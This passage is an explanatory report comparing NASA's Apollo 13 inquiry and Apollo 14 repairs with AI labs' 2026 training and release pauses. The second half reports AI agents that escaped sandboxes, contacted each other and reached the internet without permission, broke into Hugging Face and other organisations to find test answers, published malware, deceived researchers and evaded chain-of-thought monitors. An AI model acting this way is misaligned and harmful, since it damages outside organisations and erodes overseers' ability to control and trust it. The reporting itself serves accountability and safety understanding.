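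Paine replied that NASA already had the safety panel, which reported to him outside the normal chain of command. He thought outsiders alone would not be enough, because a system as complicated as Apollo needed a large full-time organisation to find something as small as a bad switch. In his view, outsiders were needed to ask broader questions about whether that organisation was working. This was a reasonable argument for having both, but neither had found the switch before Apollo 13.

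Mosher then asked who would be responsible in future for raising the kind of question that nobody had asked about the tank. Paine admitted that NASA had not yet decided what to change. He doubted that anyone would ever identify a single "villain of Apollo 13", because the accident had required several separate failures. Mosher replied that he wanted to know whose job it would be next time, not to find a villain, and Paine could not yet tell him.

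Near the end of the hearing, Karth, who was presiding, recalled that investigators had asked NASA to re-examine its oxygen systems after the 1967 fire, much as the board was now doing. The board's lawyer, George Malley, had also worked on that investigation and indicated that Karth was right. Cortright conceded that NASA nevertheless had "another oxygen fire on our hands". He and most of the board thought the earlier review of the tank had not been thorough.

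Karth also asked whether current management procedures were adequate to prevent a similar accident. Cortright said he could not promise that with complete confidence. The procedures were generally good, but an unsafe tank had got through them. He declined to rank design, manufacturing, testing and management by their contribution to the accident.

Karth asked in a written follow-up whether NASA needed major changes in the way it worked. Paine replied on 30 June that NASA's response would avoid the specific things that had led to the accident and that reviews under way would strengthen management. He did not name a major change. His reply was much vaguer than his answers about the hardware and did little to address Hechler's complaint.

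The Senate committee met again that day. Paine brought Myers and Petrone to explain the modifications and the plan for resuming flights, Cortright to report on the latest tests, and Harrington to answer questions about the safety panel's review. Paine announced the January launch date the same day, so the hearing let senators examine NASA's decision but not take part in it.

### NASA as its own investigator

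Critics can fairly object that NASA investigated itself. Nearly all the board's members worked for the agency, Paine had chosen them, and they reported to him. Most of their data came from Houston, where a man who had approved the tank led the parallel investigation. Houston's Apollo office also handled the requests for tests and would oversee the remaining tests. Everyone involved had reason to hope for an explanation that would let Apollo continue, and a defective tank was much easier to fix than problems in how NASA was run.

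Karth thought the report itself answered much of this, and said it gave him confidence that an "in-house investigation" could criticise where criticism was due. He had a point, since the board blamed NASA as well as its contractors for the wrong switches. When Fulton suggested that nobody had been negligent and that the state of the art had simply advanced, Cortright answered "Not entirely" and pointed to deficiencies in the tank's design and handling. The test that revealed the problem with the switches took place in Houston, whose managers had little to gain from an embarrassing result.

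The published evidence is a stronger reason to accept the board's findings than the good character of its members. NASA published the test methods, the flight measurements and the reasoning that connected them, so an outside engineer who doubted that 65 volts would weld the switches could test a similar switch. Members of the safety panel and a congressional employee also watched the investigation, which would have made it harder to suppress an inconvenient result. The board could still have been wrong, but accepting its conclusions about the cause of the fire did not require trusting NASA.

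The reply is weaker on management. Laboratory tests could not reproduce the telephone calls made before launch or show whether Apollo's managers had been too confident. The project management panel examined these matters and found serious gaps in what the managers knew, but only two of the board's nine recommendations dealt mainly with decision-making or the supervision of contractors, and none dealt with how headquarters set Apollo's budget or schedule. Headquarters may have done nothing wrong, but the board was not well placed to find out, because Paine had appointed it and it reported to him. The observers and congressmen relied mostly on the evidence the board had gathered.

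The inadequate review after the 1967 fire also shows that a sound recommendation is not enough. The safeguard most relevant to that failure was Paine's request that the safety panel check, before Apollo 14 flew, how managers were carrying out the new recommendations. Without that check, only the people making the repairs would have judged whether they had done enough.

Nobody outside NASA had to approve the return to flight. Paine promised not to launch until he and his colleagues were confident that they had removed the conditions that caused the accident, but he did not say how others could measure that confidence. In June 1970, outsiders could check NASA's explanation of the fire in considerable detail, but they had to rely much more on Paine's judgment of whether Apollo 14 would be safe enough to fly, and he was also responsible for the mission.

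## The spacecraft changes and the delay of Apollo 14

The repairs that Paine approved on 30 June came from a list Petrone had drawn up three days earlier. The list followed the board's nine recommendations fairly closely but added a third oxygen tank, which the board had not asked for. Paine, Myers and Petrone explained how NASA would respond to each recommendation at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, also on 30 June.

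| | What the board recommended | NASA's response in June 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep wiring and unsealed motors out of the oxygen, or otherwise prevent an electrical fire; use less material that can burn | Redesign the tank and the fuel cells' oxygen valve |
| 2 | Put the new oxygen system through rigorous tests | Test the new design, its backups and its operation |
| 3 | Improve the warnings in the spacecraft and in Mission Control | Add alarms in both places |
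| 4 | Review supplies and emergency equipment for use in a "lifeboat" | Continue a review already under way in Houston |
| 5 | Finish the tests on the accident and look into an electrical fault in the lunar module | Finish the tests and seal the lunar module's batteries against leaks |
| 6 | When a critical part misbehaves before launch, present its whole history and involve an expert on it | Widen the checks of a part's history and assemble the experts earlier |
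| 7 | Re-examine every system that holds dense oxygen or another strong oxidiser | Order reviews across the agency |
| 8 | Study how materials burn in strong oxidisers | Give the research to the Lewis centre in Ohio |
| 9 | Reassess every Apollo subsystem and the engineers responsible for it, down to the suppliers | Review them all, and include Skylab, the planned space station |

### Taking the sparks out of the tank

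Engineers removed the fans and their motors from the tank. They replaced the Teflon-coated wires with wires sheathed in stainless steel, and made the quantity probe from stainless steel instead of aluminium. They also changed the tank's cap so that workers no longer had to rotate the probe during assembly, which they had done without being able to see the wires.

NASA also removed the thermostatic switches, which had welded shut on the launch pad, although it could have ordered replacements that worked at 65 volts. According to Van Leuven's *Modified Apollo Cryogenic Oxygen Tank Design*, Beech instead added a temperature sensor to the heater. The old sensor, on the quantity probe, had not revealed the overheating because its gauge could not read above about 80 °F.

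This change replaced an automatic safeguard with a reading that somebody had to watch, which made the instructions for handling the tank more important. They mattered even more if launch crews kept using the 65-volt supply, which saved three or four hours. Petrone told the senators that crews might do so, and he considered the higher voltage harmless during normal filling. The Apollo 13 Investigation Team in Houston, which studied the repairs and helped carry them out, also developed new servicing procedures for Apollo 14.

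The new tank still contained materials that could burn. Some Teflon insulators stayed in the quantity probe because engineers had not found a satisfactory substitute, and even steel will burn in oxygen at 900 psi if something ignites it. The repair therefore relied mainly on removing sources of sparks, which bothered James Gehrig, the Senate committee's staff director. He pointed out that before the 1967 cabin fire, designers had also relied on having nothing in the cabin that could start a fire. They were wrong, and the designers of the original oxygen tank made much the same mistake.

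Petrone disagreed that it was the same mistake. After 1967, NASA had assumed that a fire could start in the cabin and had chosen materials that would stop burning by themselves in oxygen at 5 psi. No such materials were available for the tank, where the pressure was far higher. Engineers had therefore tested the tank's wiring at high voltage after assembly and reasoned that nothing could damage it once the tank was sealed. Petrone thought the error was failing to foresee the overheating, and that nobody could design for every kind of abuse.

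Gehrig was right about the old tank, because sealing it could not protect the wires from a heater inside. The new design still depended on preventing sparks, but it encased the wires in steel and kept motors out of the oxygen, which is much better protection than a test the wires had passed years before.

### A third tank, a battery and drinking water

NASA needed a third oxygen tank on Apollo 14 because it had taken out the fans. None of the review board's nine recommendations mentions a third tank, though accounts of Apollo 14 often credit it to the board. NASA's own anniversary series lists the tank among the board's recommendations and describes it as added redundancy.

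The fans in the old tanks had kept the oxygen mixed. In weightlessness, warm fluid does not rise away from a heater, so the oxygen can separate into regions of different density, and the pressure can drop suddenly when they mix. Petrone said that earlier crews had flown for about 50 hours without using the fans, but only with tanks at least 35 percent full. Nobody knew how a tank without fans would behave below that level. With three tanks, the crew would not have to run any of them that low. NASA had already planned a third tank for Apollo 16, so it could bring that design forward and modify it. Engineers also gave each tank three heaters on two separate electrical supplies, where the old tank had two on one supply.

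The third tank went into an empty bay of the service module, away from the shelf that held the other two. The separation mattered because tank 1 had failed along with tank 2 on Apollo 13. Cortright told the senators that the shock might have opened a relief valve on tank 1, or that flying metal might have cracked one of its pipes, but the tests could not determine which had happened.

Senator Spessard Holland of Florida asked what would stop a similar accident from disabling all three tanks. Myers replied that NASA "just cannot design against" one bursting tank damaging another close by, so it had to keep tanks from bursting at all. He understated the protection the third tank offered. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions, the third tank as flown was isolated from the other two and would assure the crew of enough oxygen. This made it easier to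 survive a fire, which the redesign had also made less likely.

The auxiliary battery and the emergency drinking water had the same purpose. Neither was on Petrone's list in June, and both probably came out of the review of lifeboat supplies. They were sensible additions given what had nearly run out on Apollo 13. When the crew cast off the lunar module shortly before re-entry, it had enough oxygen left for 124 hours, but only enough water for about five and a half hours and enough electricity for less than five. The crew had also used about half the charge in one of the command module's batteries and had to recharge it from the lunar module. On Apollo 14, the new battery would back up the fuel cells if they failed, and the command module would carry five gallons of extra water.

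NASA's changes to the warnings were less complete. On Apollo 13, the shock of the accident had closed the oxygen valves of two fuel cells. The crew's indicators did not show this because they registered a closure only when the hydrogen valve had also closed. Engineers added a warning for the closure of any single valve. The board thought this warning might have let the crew keep those fuel cells running a little longer, but without changing the outcome.

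The board had also asked NASA to change the spacecraft's alarm system so that one alarm could no longer block another. Petrone said NASA "had to resort to" a second set of alarms in Mission Control, which would reduce the effect of the blocking but not remove it. Because the board had asked for changes "where appropriate", NASA could still say it had carried out the recommendation. Paine's condition that NASA implement the recommendations before flying left the agency some discretion over what counted as implementing them.

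### Looking for the same weakness elsewhere

Besides changing the tank, engineers redesigned the fuel cells' oxygen valve to keep its Teflon-coated wires away from the oxygen. They also traced a brief short circuit in Apollo 13's lunar module, unrelated to the oxygen fire, to a probable leak of battery fluid. Petrone expected to prevent another cheaply by sealing the places where the fluid could get out.

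Paine told three of NASA's associate administrators, whose offices covered robotic missions and research as well as crewed flight, to look for similar hazards and report by 25 August. Myers ordered his engineers to study every Apollo subsystem, including the rocket and the ground equipment, for other "sympathetic failures", in which the loss of one part also disables its backup. Paine also sent the board's full report to Mstislav Keldysh of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, to help protect cosmonauts from a similar accident.

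The sixth recommendation dealt with the kind of decision that had put a damaged tank into space. NASA already had a team of specialists from different fields to solve problems in flight, but the team began work only with the final countdown. It would now start about six weeks before launch. Tank 2 had failed to empty 19 days before Apollo 13's launch, so the new rule would have made those specialists available to study it.

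NASA also told test engineers to review the history of any part that had not worked properly and present their findings to the project engineer. Petrone said that quality specialists had already been reviewing such histories. If so, the practice failed with tank 2, because the managers who cleared it never heard about the dropped shelf. Requiring test engineers to present the history was an improvement, but it still depended on them recognising what mattered.

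In its letter to Paine, Harrington's safety panel wanted the improved checks on unusual problems put into effect immediately. It thought the value of the research and the reviews of engineering teams would depend on how NASA carried them out. Engineers could not test whether managers would ask better questions the way they could test a new tank before launch.

The panel put more blame on human judgment than on the management system. In a written question, Gehrig listed several gaps that looked to him like management failures, including the lack of any procedure for checking the switches against the ground equipment at Kennedy. Harrington answered that people had made a series of separate decisions without seeing how the effects might add up. He thought the existing procedures would have let them respond if they had seen this. His answer explains part of what went wrong, but a routine voltage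 check of the kind Gehrig said was missing could have found the mismatch without any special insight.

### How the launch date moved

Apollo 14 was already behind schedule when Apollo 13 launched. According to *Moonport*, NASA first scheduled Apollo 14 for February 1970, then moved it to July, October and December, and finally to January 1971.

| Planned launch | What had changed |
|---|---|
| February 1970 | Original date |
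| July 1970 | Postponed before the accident |
| October 1970 | Postponed before the accident; still the plan when Apollo 13 flew |
| 3 December 1970 | Target set in May, while the board was investigating |
| 31 January 1971 | Announced on 30 June, to allow time for the repairs |

Apollo 14 launched almost a year after its original date, but about eight months of that delay came before the accident. NASA's figure of two months counts from the December date, which NASA set after the accident, so that date is a poor baseline for the accident's whole effect. The figure measures how much the schedule moved once managers knew what they had to rebuild.

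Some smaller disagreements are easy to resolve. *Moonport* once gives the final launch date as 13 January, evidently a slip, since its own account of the launch has 31 January. It also dates the schedule change to early July, when headquarters issued the new timetable, although Paine had announced the date on 30 June. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* counts three postponements in six months instead of four in all, which makes sense if it leaves out the earliest one.

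The Moon's motion also helped determine the 59 days between the December and January dates. Astronauts needed the Sun low over the landing site so that shadows would show the craters and slopes. Those conditions return about every 29.5 days, and 59 days is two cycles. If the spacecraft could not be ready for the launch opportunity at the start of January, NASA had to wait for the one at the end of the month. The length of the delay is therefore only a rough measure of how long the repair took.

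### What filled the months

After engineers designed, built and tested the new parts, workers at Kennedy had to install them in a spacecraft that had been there since November 1969 and then recheck it. NASA dates the start of the modifications there to late July. The main work on the oxygen system seems to have come later, since *Moonport* reports that workers took the command and service modules out of a test chamber for that work on 17 September.

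Crews had meanwhile used the same chamber to rehearse in the near-vacuum of high altitude. According to NASA, the flight crew of Alan Shepard, Roosa and Edgar Mitchell completed their test of the command module on 1 September, and the backup crew completed theirs two days later. Testing before the main modifications saved time, but the tests could not check parts that workers had not yet installed.

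NASA also used the delay to fix a problem in the rocket. During Apollo 13's launch, the second stage had shaken so violently along its length, a vibration engineers call pogo, that its centre engine shut down about two minutes early. The review board left this problem aside because it had not caused the oxygen fire. For Apollo 14, engineers added a helium reservoir to damp the vibration, a device to shut the engine down if that failed, and simpler fuel valves on all five of the stage's engines. *Moonport* describes this work as finished in June, so it was not the reason for the January launch date.

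Apollo 14 also had more ordinary problems. On 15 April, two days after the oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13, a technician punctured a unit in Apollo 14's command module and spilled a pint of coolant over the equipment. The repair took about a month, but by then nobody needed to hurry. In late October, workers found that paint had stuck the rocket's second stage to the first, which might have kept them from separating in flight. They removed the upper stages, cleaned the joint and reassembled the rocket by 2 November. The delay may have given them time to find this fault, but it may also have helped cause the fault, since the stages had been standing together since at least May.

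Grounding a spacecraft prevents deaths in flight while it lasts, but it does not automatically make the next flight safer. The Apollo 14 delay clearly created some work. Because the launch had moved, managers decided to check the lunar module's fuel valves for leaks again. To reach them, workers had to remove the module from its test chamber and separate its two halves. The checks lasted until the end of August, and the crew could not repeat the chamber test until 18 September. Harrington's panel had warned Paine in June that a long delay could weaken the launch team's skills and "introduce unknown risks". Paine told the Senate committee that maintaining those skills would be one of NASA's main concerns.

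The astronauts had more time to practise. Roosa spent over 1,000 hours in the command module simulator. In August, Shepard and Mitchell studied an ancient impact crater in Germany, because NASA had moved their landing from Littrow to Fra Mauro, the hilly region that Apollo 13 failed to reach. They also trained with a two-wheeled cart for tools and rocks. NASA tightened its medical rules after exposure to measles forced a late change in Apollo 13's crew. For three weeks before launch, it kept the Apollo 14 astronauts away from almost everyone except their families and the staff who had to work with them.

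Workers rolled the rocket out to the pad on 9 November, and the last checks continued there. By then Paine had left NASA. He had announced his resignation in July, and Low became acting administrator in September. Low had approved the repairs with Paine, so the decision remained with someone already familiar with the accident.

Senior managers from headquarters and the heads of the three crewed spaceflight centres met on 17 and 18 December to decide whether the mission was ready. According to NASA, they agreed to hold a full countdown rehearsal in January and to proceed to launch if it revealed no problems. The new oxygen tanks had passed their checks by 18 January, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, and the rehearsal ended the next day.

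Those checks came more than two weeks after the launch opportunity at the start of January, so the schedule had little obvious slack. However, engineers might have finished sooner with an earlier deadline.

### The cost, and the missions that never flew

Paine and Petrone's early estimate was that the modifications and related changes would cost $10 million to $15 million, which NASA would pay from the existing Apollo budget. Paine also told the senators that both the accident and the quality of North American's work on the redesign would count in deciding the company's performance fee for 1970. This gave the company a financial reason to do the work well.

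The delay itself saved money. The House Appropriations Committee had already recommended postponing Apollo 14 until 1971, so that NASA would pay for one Apollo flight in the budget year instead of two, and the House had cut $106.1 million from the agency's request. When Holland asked how much the new schedule would save, Myers estimated $20 million. He said the saving and the cost of the repair came out "approximately even".

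The repair explains the postponement well enough, given how late the new tanks were ready, though the January date also suited the House, and NASA may have wanted to please Congress. The budget removed a reason to rush. An organisation that loses money every week it waits is under much more pressure to hurry than NASA was in 1970.

NASA also cancelled three later missions in 1970, separately from the grounding. It dropped Apollo 20 in January, three months before the accident, and used its rocket for Skylab. On 2 September, Paine cancelled two more landings, then numbered Apollo 15 and 19, and renumbered the rest so that the programme would end with Apollo 17. NASA attributes the September decision to budget constraints. Two scientific advisory boards had urged Paine to fly all the remaining missions, but dropping two would save money and free rockets and spacecraft for other uses.

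The accident may have influenced the decision to cancel later Apollo missions. John Young, who later commanded Apollo 16, believed that NASA cancelled them partly for fear of losing a crew, and people at the agency probably did consider that risk in the summer of 1970. But NASA had cancelled Apollo 20 before the accident, and Congress was already cutting the budget. Apollo 14 flew once its spacecraft was repaired, whereas fixing the oxygen tank would not have restored the cancelled missions.

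### What the flight of Apollo 14 could prove

Apollo 14 lifted off on 31 January 1971, forty minutes late because of rain clouds. Shepard and Mitchell landed at Fra Mauro on 5 February, about 175 feet from their target, and the crew returned to Earth on 9 February. According to NASA's *Command and Service Module Performance*, the system supplied the fuel cells and the cabin satisfactorily throughout the mission.

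Apollo 14 tested how the redesigned tank operated without fans. Rice notes in *Apollo 14 Flight Support and System Performance* that the new system had not been tested in orbit, so engineers had to rely on extensive analysis before the flight. Petrone had told the senators in June that only a flight could provide prolonged weightlessness. NASA could have launched the new tanks into Earth orbit first, but it chose to try them on a mission to the Moon, with a third tank as a backup in case the analysis was wrong.

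The flight was a much weaker test of whether NASA had removed the danger of fire. Seven crews, on Apollo 7 to 13, had flown with the old type of tank, and only one had a fire. On that record alone, Apollo 14 would have had about a six in seven chance of avoiding a fire even with the old tanks, so a flight without a fire was only slightly more likely with a perfect repair than with no repair. The difference was probably even smaller, because the fire on Apollo 13 had followed eight hours of abnormal heating that launch crews were unlikely to repeat.

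The fan motors were gone, steel covered the wires, and there was no longer a switch that could weld shut. Engineers could inspect and test these changes on the ground before launch. This was better evidence for the repair than the flight record, because showing from the record alone that fires had become rare would have taken many flights.

Apollo 14 also had a fault that nobody had predicted. A few hours after launch, Roosa tried to join the command module to the lunar module, but the latches failed to catch until his sixth attempt. According to NASA, the crew inspected the mechanism and found only scratches, and engineers guessed that debris had blocked it and later come loose. If the sixth attempt had also failed, NASA would have lost a second Moon landing in a row, even though its new oxygen tanks were working properly.

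## What AI companies paused in 2026

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused about a dozen separate activities. Several of the pauses overlapped, and the companies often disclosed a pause only when it was partly or wholly over. This makes them harder to follow than NASA's grounding of Apollo in 1970, which was a single pause after one accident and was public from the start.

### Two pauses before the summer break-ins

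In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It had also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working on a problem. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty and returned them to use only after fixing them. Anthropic described the freeze as a stop to changes, which is narrower than a stop to training.

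That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Customers kept their existing products but got fewer improvements.

Around the same time of year, OpenAI paused access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had given some staff access to the model, then suspended the access after seeing it misbehave. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat service, but it got out of its sandbox and posted them on a public website for code. In another, it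 tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve.

The public post did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. Although staff closed it quickly, other people working on the same public benchmark had already seen the idea, and several later record entries cite it.

OpenAI did not give dates for the suspension. When it published its account on 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks under new monitoring, so the pause had probably ended by the start of July. Customers could not have noticed the pause because OpenAI had not released the model.

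### The Hugging Face break-in and what OpenAI stopped

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators linked a break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's own agents. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI gave a much fuller history on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that agents were reaching the internet, although the company had allowed neither. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service. Tests of the models' hacking abilities then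 resumed. The leaders responsible for the repair did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

The decision to launch Apollo 13 had gone wrong in a similar way: in both cases, someone else involved had information that the decision-makers lacked. NASA's managers dealt with a loose fill tube without hearing about the eight hours of heating, just as OpenAI's leaders dealt with a broken service without understanding the behaviour behind it.

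By 8 July the agents had regained access to the internet. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test of hacking ability, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going, because they had read that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra hacking could not have improved their scores.

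An unreleased research model caused most of the damage. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) identifies the other model as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Agents running Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company acknowledged its part on 21 July.

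The agents also got into four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that number comes from the company's broader review and includes activity outside this incident.

OpenAI stopped several activities for different lengths of time. On 19 July it began shutting down the runs of the hacking test. It quarantined the research model and halted the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. Some were still waiting for security upgrades on 26 August.

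On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks, without giving the start or end date. ABC News reported that the company "would pause" some training, but OpenAI's statement described a pause that had already happened. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this first pause to July.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. The company first wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended, and it was gathering that evidence through smaller training runs and tests. Product work continued throughout, and OpenAI said the incident had not affected the availability of its products.

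### Anthropic checks its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, found signs that day that Claude might have reached the internet, and immediately stopped all such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The earliest cases were in April.

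Claude's instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a testing company. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models had no barrier to break through.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs of that test, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but none of the runs stopped for that reason. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third case, an unreleased research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

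Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Nobody had complained, so without the review Anthropic might have kept running the same tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

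Anthropic then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for several weeks in the environments it considered higher-risk. When it disclosed this on 31 August, most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Hacking tests had also resumed by then, both internally and at outside organisations.

Anthropic paused training only in the higher-risk environments, according to its description and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan wrote that the company had paused "training of unreleased models", which makes the pause sound broader than it was. Anthropic also continued to release models. On 1 September, the day after it disclosed the pause, it released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

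Some people in the industry credited both companies' training pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. The letter may have encouraged the companies to pause for longer or to talk about their pauses. But it was a response to the break-ins, and the first stops followed from what the companies found in their own systems. OpenAI had not acted on earlier warning signs, but it began shutting down its hacking test after the alarm on 19 July. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found signs of trouble.

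### Astra, a pause that began with a test result

OpenAI also paused some work because of what a model could do, before that model had caused an incident. On 6 August the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model reaches the critical level in OpenAI's safety framework if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

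OpenAI announced the finding on 7 August. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also delayed the release until it had done more testing. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

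OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the partial pause. It gave access first to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying customers and outside developers within days. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

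By then the company had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. When the pause ended, the dangerous ability remained, but with better protection around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected security boundaries better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. Those monitors were one of OpenAI's main safeguards, so the evidence for releasing Astra was mixed.

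A few days later OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, though existing subscribers kept their access. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing capacity, although the timing could make it look like another safety measure.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet because of a configuration error. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models.

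The public learned of the pause several days later. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and news of the pause followed within hours. Condon placed the decision to pause after that disclosure, so readers could easily have thought that the incidents on government websites were the reason. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), published a month later, attributes the pause to the research model's access to the internet.

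The government incidents seem to have been fairly mild. In one, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. In another, they found access keys to Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe his company had seen.

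OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again. Training restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The pause had also covered internal use of the company's most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI described the new precautions in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October.

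OpenAI also planned to retrain the model involved from a fresh start. This goes further than repairing a sandbox, which doesn't change the model's tendencies. Retraining might remove them, though similar training could produce them again.

The largest training run, which OpenAI had held back in August, was still on hold on the 26th of that month. Reuters reported that training of the most advanced models had resumed in October but did not mention this run, so OpenAI may have started it, changed it or dropped it.

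The September pause did not slow OpenAI's public business much. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, dates the release of two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to about the week the pause began. OpenAI held its annual developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, while training was still suspended.

The day before the conference, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had released at the start of the month. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent in finishing tasks, but this had to be weighed against unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the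 tasks they had set.

Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Gangwar called it a cancellation. A cancelled release is not strictly a pause, since the company does not intend to resume it. Customers would have seen little difference in September, because they kept GPT-6 Astra either way.

Several academics welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate withholding the product. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. He wanted companies to slow deployment while continuing research. That policy is reasonable for a model with known faults, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in,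 which happened during research.

### Anthropic in October and November

On 9 October Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its post *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

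This measure was narrow, since it removed one tool from the tests and let them continue. It was broader than the summer's precautions in one respect, because it applied to every internal evaluation and not just those that measured hacking.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining, announced in November, differed from its earlier pauses in having no particular incident behind it.

### The pauses side by side

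The table sorts these cases by kind of pause. None of them was a withdrawal.

| What stopped | Kind of pause | Trigger | Dates or length | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments | Training | Faulty environments | About a month from April | 31 August |
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | Internal use | The model exceeded its instructions | Ended by about early July | 20 July |
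| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Internal use and some training | Hugging Face break-in | From July; some still paused on 26 August | By 18 August |
| OpenAI: RL on models meant for release | Training | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities | Two weeks in the summer | 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Training | The same | Still on hold on 26 August | 18 August |
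| Anthropic: tests of hacking ability | Internal use | Break-ins found in its records | From 23 July; resumed by 31 August | 30 July |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Training | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | 31 August |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Internal use, training and release | Test results | From 7 August; release on 3 September | 7 August |
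| OpenAI: its most advanced models | Training and internal use | A research model reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | By 26 September |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Poor results in safety tests | Held back in September | 28 September |
| Anthropic: live internet access in internal evaluations | Internal use | Unintended actions on real websites | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Training | No specific incident | At least six weeks | November |

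Ten of these twelve pauses affected only training or internal use. The other two delayed or prevented a release, and both followed test results for a model that OpenAI had not yet released. After an incident, the companies mostly paused internal work.

The count depends on how one divides the cases. For example, OpenAI's measures after Hugging Face take up three rows, but someone might count them as one pause. Combining them would not change the pattern, because all three concerned training or internal use.

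### Why released models stayed available

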